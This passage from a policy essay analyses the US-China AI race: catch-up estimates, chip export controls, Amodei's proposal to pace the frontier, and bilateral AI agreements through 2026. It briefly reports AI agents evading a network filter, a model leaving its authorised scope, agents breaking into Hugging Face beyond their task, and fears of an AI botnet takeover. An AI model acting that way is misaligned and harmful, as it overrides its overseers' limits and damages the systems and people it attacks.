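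Tan predicts that "warning shots" of this kind will not slow a race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. The companies' conduct in 2026 counts somewhat against him. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and paused more in September, after an agent got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters reported that it also shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. These steps risked losing ground to strong competitors, but they were temporary, and rival governments did less, planning a channel to discuss AI incidents. Tan also treats the probability of disaster as known, but an incident can change a government's estimate of it. If a government came to think that one racer posed a 10 per cent risk rather than 5, it would lose its reason to cheat on a restrained rival, though it might still race against one that was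 racing.

A visible disaster might not produce restraint either. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do to a city, and Stalin responded by building one. The first limits on nuclear tests came 18 years later. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can exceed their instructions, and also that they can break into a well-known technology company. An intelligence service could see that ability as a reason to want such agents of its own.

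## The argument that restraint would hand the advantage to China

American opponents of slowing AI development usually argue that China would carry on regardless. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *The free world must prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party has "a clear path to being competitive" once it understands the stakes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, so that "every month counts". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

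The argument needs four premises:

1. If the United States slowed down, China would keep going and overtake it.
2. A Chinese lead would give China great power over other countries.
3. The United States could not win the lead back in time.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the extra danger that comes from racing.

### How soon China would catch up

80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, China's best models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The gap remained almost two years after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and many people thought China had drawn level.

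If the United States halved its pace while China kept to its own, the two would be level after 13 months. This assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's, but the newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that it does. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. They train on the answers of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply, and get ideas through leaks and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

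The useful question is therefore how wide the gap would be if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The table applies this division to a simple case in which China starts 6.5 months behind and matches the American pace, and the United States then halves its pace. The first column gives the share of China's progress that depends on new American progress and so slows with it.

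| Share of China's pace that depends on American progress | American lead after one year | Time until China draws level | Extra time for safety work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| One quarter | 2 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| One half | 3.5 months | 26 months | 13 months |
| Three quarters | 5 months | 52 months | 26 months |

Nobody has measured this share, and it could change during a slowdown if Chinese companies learned to do without American models. Still, the premise that China would quickly overtake the United States holds only in the upper rows. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what American companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

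It also considers a rule requiring companies to hold finished models back for longer testing before release. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from, so the lead might survive or even grow. But the rule would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would do little about accidents there before release.

### What chips add

The United States has a much larger lead over China in chips than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it has about nine times China's AI compute, while 80,000 Hours estimates roughly sixteen times. The difference between these estimates matters less than it seems, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. Nine times as much compute puts the United States a little over three doublings ahead, and sixteen times puts it four doublings ahead.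 In either case, giving up half its compute would shrink its lead by one doubling.

Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and can put more AI systems to work in its economy or armed forces. He considers three ways the American advantage in compute could fail. China might pool its chips while American companies could not, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling could remove much of the advantage. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, and five American companies shared the nine equally, each company would have 1.8 units.

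China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's total compute would equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by smuggling chips and renting American ones in foreign data centres. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, but Parrack's figures point in the same direction.

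Advocates of strict controls therefore weaken the case against slowing down, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic wrote in *2028 AI leadership* that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. A country with such an advantage can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, provided the controls hold.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be decisive

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* similarly separates the claim that some possible AI would give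 a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the other claims needed to argue for racing.

The United States has been about half a year ahead of China since early 2025 and has not gained anything like domination over it. This is some evidence that a lead of this size, though worth having, is not decisive at present levels of capability. Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, gave the United States a real advantage in finding software flaws, but 80,000 Hours expects China to match it within months. Aschenbrenner could answer that what counts is who leads when AI becomes far more powerful, and a government cannot be sure of seeing that moment in advance.

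There is even less evidence that a Chinese lead would be permanent. If China moved a few months ahead, American companies would still have many times China's compute, and they could download the best models of most Chinese companies. To make its lead last, China would have to take measures such as no longer releasing its models, or using its lead to hold the United States back, for instance by attacking its computer networks.

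### Comparing the two dangers

A Chinese lead, even a large and lasting one, would justify racing only if it were worse than the danger that racing adds. Suppose that if the United States slowed down, the chance of losing control of AI would fall from 15 to 5 per cent, but the chance of Chinese domination would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, racing would be the better choice, with a combined risk of 20 per cent against 25. If loss of control were twice as bad, the weighted totals would be 35 for racing and 30 for slowing down, so the United States should slow down.

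So the conclusion depends on how bad Chinese domination would be, and advocates of racing seldom compare it with extinction. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei is concerned because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". That is a good reason not to want to live under Chinese rule, but it is weaker evidence of how China would treat other countries. Still, a government with few checks at home would also have few on how it used its power abroad. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant, nobody could assume that the United States would control its own systems.

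Aschenbrenner gives a different reason for wanting the lead. He thinks the greatest danger is a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first, and writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". On this view, a lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses the extra time to be more careful, so an advocate who accepts the point needs to explain when the leader should slow down.

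### Restraint by one side and by both

The argument so far assumes that the United States slows down alone. If China also held back, the argument could no longer claim that China would keep going. It would have to claim instead that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. This is the objection from verification, and facts about China's ambitions do not establish it.

The present gap also makes Chinese cheating less dangerous to the United States than American cheating would be to China. A secret Chinese programme would first have to close the six-month gap, while an American one would start ahead, with many more chips. A Chinese realist therefore has a stronger case against restraint than an American one, at least if the agreement left existing chips where they are.

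Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that the short American lead is a reason to seek an agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the lead would allow. In the table above, China would catch up after 52 months even if three quarters of its pace depended on American progress, and the United States would have gained only about two extra years. If Lifland is right about how long it would take to make AI safe, a unilateral American slowdown will not be enough.

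He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He takes the China argument seriously, but would test its premise that China will race regardless before acting on it.

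### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The best-known attempt to combine restraint with competition was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how far a group of agents could go beyond its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

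Pacing, as he meant it, would let companies keep training models but leave time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause pointless because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid such agreements. The third is coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to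 set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei offered the nuclear talks between the superpowers as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The newspaper objects that nobody could measure such a speed from outside a data centre.

Alongside his plan to slow AI development, Amodei asked Washington to keep China behind. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted it to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also wanted better protection against theft and unauthorised copying of models.

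If only democracies slow down, export controls reduce China's compute and less copying reduces what it gains by following. Both give the United States more time before China catches up. Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary, took a position close to Amodei's. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she argues that the United States should outcompete China on the technology and work with it on the risks.

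Amodei (2026) made the China argument more plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Lifland thought the proposal was a step in the right direction but relied too much on an American slowdown.

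### Holding China back while asking it to cooperate

Restricting China's access to compute makes a slowdown by democracies safer, but it also makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if Washington wants cooperation on safety while maintaining those restrictions, the question from Beijing's perspective is "what exactly does that cooperation look like". An agreement on Amodei's terms would preserve the American lead, so China would be accepting limits while it was behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

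Pressure can push a rival to negotiate, as American missiles in Europe did before the INF Treaty, but Washington had offered to give those missiles up. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls even while it negotiates, which leaves Washington little to offer China except a lower risk of catastrophe and an American promise to slow down.

The New Indian Express draws on a race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the follower is tempted to sprint if the leader pauses. The newspaper argues that the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply will not make it stop. This is only partly convincing, because a follower with fewer chips is less likely to overtake the leader and so has less reason to sprint. But chip controls do not make the follower fear catastrophe more, and they may make Chinese officials suspect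 that American warnings are a pretext.

### Chinese officials and scholars

Many Chinese officials and commentators saw the warnings as a pretext. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many companies used the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

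Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, described the American companies' alliance as a response to Chinese competition and an attempt to keep investors enthusiastic. But the China Daily article also supported cooperation wherever neither country can manage the consequences alone, and Chinese standards and internet regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

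The head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. He stressed the danger that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, and he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. These concerns are more about American power than about losing control of AI, so they give China a reason to build its own AI rather than to stop.

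In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that the language of a race obscures how far research, talent and supply chains still cross borders, rewards speed over safety and openness, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. She worries particularly that a faulty AI system might be mistaken for a deliberate attack, and that officials would have little time to tell the difference because such systems act quickly.

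She does not ask either country to stop competing, and thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic when trust is so low. She proposes technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises that simulate AI failures, talks on what each side means by its terms, and channels for reporting incidents whose source is unclear. None of these would change which country leads, which is probably why they are attainable and also why they would not slow development.

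At Peking University, Qi Haotian (2025) rejects the choice between competition and cooperation and sorts relations between countries by the kind of risk involved. His article criticises Vance's speech in Paris, and the American refusal to sign the summit's declaration, as obstacles to cooperation. He expects four kinds of relationship:

| | Risk easy to identify | Risk hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
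| High risk | Joint regulation to prevent disasters, even without trust | Racing and confrontation |
| Lower risk | Joint development | Cautious separation |

Qi puts the military use of AI in command and decision-making among the high risks that are hard to identify. Loss of control seems to belong there too, since researchers disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like. If it does, his scheme predicts a race, but also suggests that clearer evidence of the danger could move the two countries towards joint regulation. He notes that governments differ over what counts as a high risk, so some are more willing to cooperate than others. The scheme deals less with relative gains, which can block an agreement even on a danger that both sides see clearly, as may have happened with MIRVs.

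### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the AI race with China exists partly because Americans talk as if there is one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American belief in such a race could bring it about.

The argument that restraint would help China could itself start a race if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where a loss of trust is enough to start one. If American politicians keep saying that the first to build powerful AI will win everything, Chinese officials have reason to think that the United States will not stop and that losing would be a disaster. They invest more, and Americans take the investment as proof that their politicians were right. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*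 describes the zero-sum account, in which whoever reaches human-level AI first wins, as especially common among American policymakers and think tanks.

Some promoters of this argument also had something to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI.

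A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. By September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, and the president was citing China as his reason to refuse. A realist would add that a government has to judge a rival by its capabilities, because intentions can change. China's models were six months behind the best American ones, which would worry Washington even without talk of a race.

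But China's capabilities do not show what it is trying to do with them. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports, and most of them give their best models away. Giving models away is an odd way to pursue exclusive control of a decisive technology, though companies short of chips and paying customers might do it to win users. Washington could learn little from it about what the Chinese government would do if one of these companies built something worth keeping secret.

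## What the United States and China have agreed and withheld on AI, 2022 to 2026

If Grieco was right, the United States and China should have reached agreements on AI where neither would gain on the other, and refused to sell technology or sign agreements where one would. They have had enough chances to do either since 2022 to test this, but only roughly, because outsiders have to judge who would have gained from each step when they already know how it turned out.

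### American chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The earlier aim fits what Grieco called a defensive positionalist, a state that objects to a gap only when it favours its rival. The new aim is closer to offensive realism, because any increase in the existing American lead counts as a gain.

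On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and it intended to refuse most applications. Its main reason was that China could use the chips to design weapons and modernise its military, which matches Powell's point that a rival's gains matter when it can turn them into force. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with slower chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department extended the controls to those.

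President Trump's second administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, in April 2025 and let them resume in July. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling China chips that are no longer the most advanced is much closer to the policy Sullivan had abandoned than to the one he announced.

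Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was closing a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 H200s provide. The same rule requires licences for shipments to five third countries.

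The theory predicts the export controls but does not easily explain the chip sales, although supporters of the sales can defend them in its terms. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that selling China some American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In the earlier example, a ban that reduced American capability by 1 unit and China's by 3 was worthwhile for Washington if its rivalry coefficient, *ψ*, was above one third. If Chinese companies could replace 2.5 of those 3 units with domestic chips, the ban would be worthwhile only if *ψ* were above 2. Two officials who fear China equally can therefore disagree about the sales because they have different estimates of what Huawei can make.

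The figures support the opponents of the sales. If the estimate Anthropic cited is right and Huawei's total compute is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, Chinese chips could replace few of the H200s. A simpler explanation for the sales is that Nvidia wants customers and the government wants revenue, both of which are absolute gains.

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. This also conflicts with the formula, under which China should welcome a trade that adds 3 to its capability and 1 to America's. Presumably China doesn't want to rely on a supplier that has already cut it off once.

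### Chinese controls on minerals and robots

China's leverage comes mostly from minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, when Trump was raising tariffs.

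The two countries came closest to a full economic conflict that autumn. In September the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted, and in October China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both sides suspended their latest measures. They kept most of the older ones, including American chip controls and a Chinese ban on selling the minerals and other sensitive goods to American military users. China has never suspended that ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

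Institutionalists would have expected this truce because each government could see what the other had done and respond in kind, and each knew it would have to keep dealing with the other. The truce is also consistent with a theory of relative gains, since it returned both sides roughly to where they had stood in August. But that theory does not necessarily predict a truce under these conditions, whereas reciprocity does.

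Oye warned that reciprocity fails when two sides cannot agree on what counts as a defection, and this also applies here. China's Commerce Ministry said the American rule on data centres violated the leaders' understandings, and threatened countermeasures. But a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, shortly after the wider truce ends on 10 January.

On 30 November China announced that exporters would need licences for certain legged robots, including some that can move at 20 kilometres an hour, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The United States had restricted some foreign-made robots in July. China made 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*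 (2026). In the same article, the analyst Jacob Feldgoise says that China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. Both governments are withholding technologies in which they lead, as states concerned about their relative position would.

### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing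 risks.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the Shenzhen meeting of 2026, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding falls under rules on military use, and the theory easily predicts it because neither country would gain on the other. Nobody can inspect a launch procedure to see whether a human is in charge, so a government that worried about cheating in general might have refused. But a government would gain almost nothing by secretly letting a machine launch its missiles, so in Coe and Vaynman's condition the prize *G* is close to zero and the agreement holds without monitoring.

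The Lima statement is weak evidence of cooperation. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that the depth of an agreement is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. As far as anyone knows, neither government was planning to let an AI system decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The statement might matter later if one of them came to fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and considered automating its response.

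The Geneva channel then lapsed when Trump returned to office, a failure that Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. A theory of relative gains doesn't explain this gap, because neither side lost anything by talking.

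### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, so the attack cannot explain the decision to talk, though it may well have shaped the discussions that followed. Fudan University reports that the trade negotiators now handle most of the AI agenda because they already meet often. Institutionalists expect cooperation to spread this way, with one established channel making the next easier to set up. But the arrangement also leaves the safety talks vulnerable to disputes over chips.

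At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

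Neither government has published rules for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.

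Even an incident report can give one side a relative gain. If American agents broke into a Chinese company by accident, Beijing would learn from a full account of the break-in what American agents can do and which defences fail against them. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how it protects sensitive information. A bare warning that an incident has happened and was not an attack would reveal much less and still serve the main purpose.

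On 10 November, Bessent also said both sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). That would be a modest form of shared testing. By early December, neither government had published any result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent's words also leave unclear whether it covers all military decisions or only major actions. Automatic guns on warships can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting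 for an order, which a rule about any military decision would forbid but a rule about major actions probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Strict human control would limit how much AI could speed up military decisions. Chinese forces want AI for that purpose, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Whichever side had the faster autonomous forces would lose more by keeping people in the loop. A realist would therefore expect the two governments to accept the principle of human control but leave its strict requirements undefined, as they have so far.

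Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said of the race itself, "We must stay ahead." In September, by contrast, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had defined fairness between the two countries as rejecting zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-sponsored supplement in the Los Angeles Times. A government that is behind has good reason to want such a norm, and Beijing's export controls suggest it doesn't apply the norm to gallium or robots.

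### The theory against the record

The table scores each step by the four kinds of agreement described in the first section. Trade measures fit none of the four but are relevant to the same question.

| Step | Kind | What relative gains predict | What happened | Other theories that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Military use | Agreement | Agreed in writing | Nearly all, since neither side gave anything up |
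| Incident channel, 2026 | Incident reporting | Agreement, and sooner | Agreed in principle, rules unpublished | Shared risk; institutionalism |
| Exchange of testing practice, 2026 | Shared testing | Caution, for fear of leaks | Promised, no published result | Institutionalism |
| Human involvement in major military action, 2026 | Military use | Refusal of a strict rule | Oral and undefined | Fear of cheating |
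| Limits on development | Development | Refusal | None agreed | Fear of cheating; doubt about the danger; profit |
| H200 sales, from 2025 | Trade | Refusal by Washington | Allowed under licence | Profit; bargaining |
| Truce over new export controls, from 2025 | Trade | Either outcome | Agreed, expires January 2027 | Institutionalism |

On a quick count, the theory does well, with two clear misses, the chip sales and the years without talks. But in most of its successes, a rival theory predicts the same outcome. An institutionalist could also have predicted the incident channel, and no theory was needed to predict that two governments would promise not to let machines start a nuclear war.

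The row on limits to development is the most important and the hardest to interpret. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thinks the September results may already be near the most that the relationship can bear.

Trump has given other reasons. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", an objection he could make even if China had no AI industry. He also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Either motive alone would prevent a treaty, so the lack of one does not show which is responsible.

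Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have proposed a limit on AI development to the other, despite Amodei's call in September for them to coordinate. There is therefore no known refusal to examine, whereas the Baruch Plan and the talks on MIRVs left proposals and counter-proposals from which historians could work out what each side feared. The absence of known proposals is consistent with a relative-gains problem, in which each side would reject the other's terms, but it is equally consistent with both governments not yet thinking the danger serious enough to bargain over.

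The leaders were due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami, with AI regulation reportedly on the agenda, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The incident channel would test the relative-gains explanation better than a limit on development, which almost every theory predicts they will avoid. Publishing a threshold for reporting incidents would not weaken either country's position, so if they cannot agree on even that, the obstacle is probably something other than relative gains. One possible obstacle is that Chinese officials see a fight inside the American government and "don't really know who they can talk to", as Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA. She said this had probably narrowed the chance of talks on AI safety since the scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

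## What publics and officials think about a rival's gains

Government decisions since 2022 give only rough clues to how much governments mind a rival's gain, because each decision had several possible causes. Survey experiments partly solve this problem. Researchers describe the same agreement to randomly chosen groups of people and change only who gains or by how much, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from that change. The main experiments concern trade, and nearly all of their respondents are ordinary Americans.

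### Who the partner is

The political scientist David Rousseau asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He changed only the other country's name. People were more likely to support the agreement when that country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

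These answers do not fit Powell's theory very well. Japan was an American ally, while Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads, so people worried about the military use of a partner's gains should have objected more to Russia. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competition, or may have thought Russia was too poor to do much with the money.

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for choice*, concluded that the importance of relative gains depends on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. He found that people often followed other rules, such as equity, and that some judged by relative gains when both sides stood to gain and by absolute gains when both stood to lose.

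If that mixture holds more widely, a person might reject an AI treaty presented as a way to share benefits and accept the same treaty presented as protection against a disaster. Rousseau did not test anything like a catastrophe, however. In his trade question, every respondent read that the partner would gain more, so the answers show which partners people distrusted but not how much they minded the gap.

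Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) varied both the division of gains and the partner across twelve scenarios, making the partner an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. Americans most favoured trade restrictions when the United States would lose ground to a rich enemy. This result is closer to what Grieco and Powell would expect, since a rich enemy has both the motive and the means to turn its gains into force.

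### Gaining less, and doing harm

The most direct test is in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek 2022), which surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read that the United States proposed to remove limits on imports, which would benefit citizens of both countries. Others read that it proposed to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt citizens of the other country. The other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X".

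About half of each group also learned that the foreigners' gain or loss would be significantly greater than the Americans' gain. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Policy and partner | Average support without the extra information | Average support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove limits on China (both gain, China more) | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits on Country X (both gain, Country X more) | 4.89 | 4.59 |
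| Impose limits on China (Americans gain, Chinese lose more) | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits on Country X (Americans gain, its citizens lose more) | 3.38 | 2.58 |

When both sides gained, people liked the policy less if the partner gained more. Support fell by 0.71 when the partner was China, and still fell substantially, from 4.71 to 4.13, when Yeung and Quek left out Republicans. This supports the realists. But average support for the deal was 3.69 even when China gained more, above the midpoint of 3.

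Yeung and Quek think the concern was particularly strong when the partner was China, because the drop for Country X was only 0.29. But by their published figures, the difference between the two drops is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Nationalists, foreign-policy hawks and Republicans reacted more strongly to China's gains than other respondents did.

The results for import limits contradict Grieco's formula. Suppose a policy brings the United States 10 and costs China 5. Under the formula, it is worth 10 + 15*k* to the United States. If it costs China 20 instead, the value rises to 10 + 30*k*, so anyone with a *k* above zero should like the policy more. In the experiment, people liked the policy less when China lost more, even during a trade war. When asked why, those who knew that Chinese citizens would lose more than Americans gained were 16 percentage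 points more likely to mention the welfare of others. Most who did so said they did not want to harm foreigners. Fear of Chinese retaliation was no more common among them than among people without the extra information.

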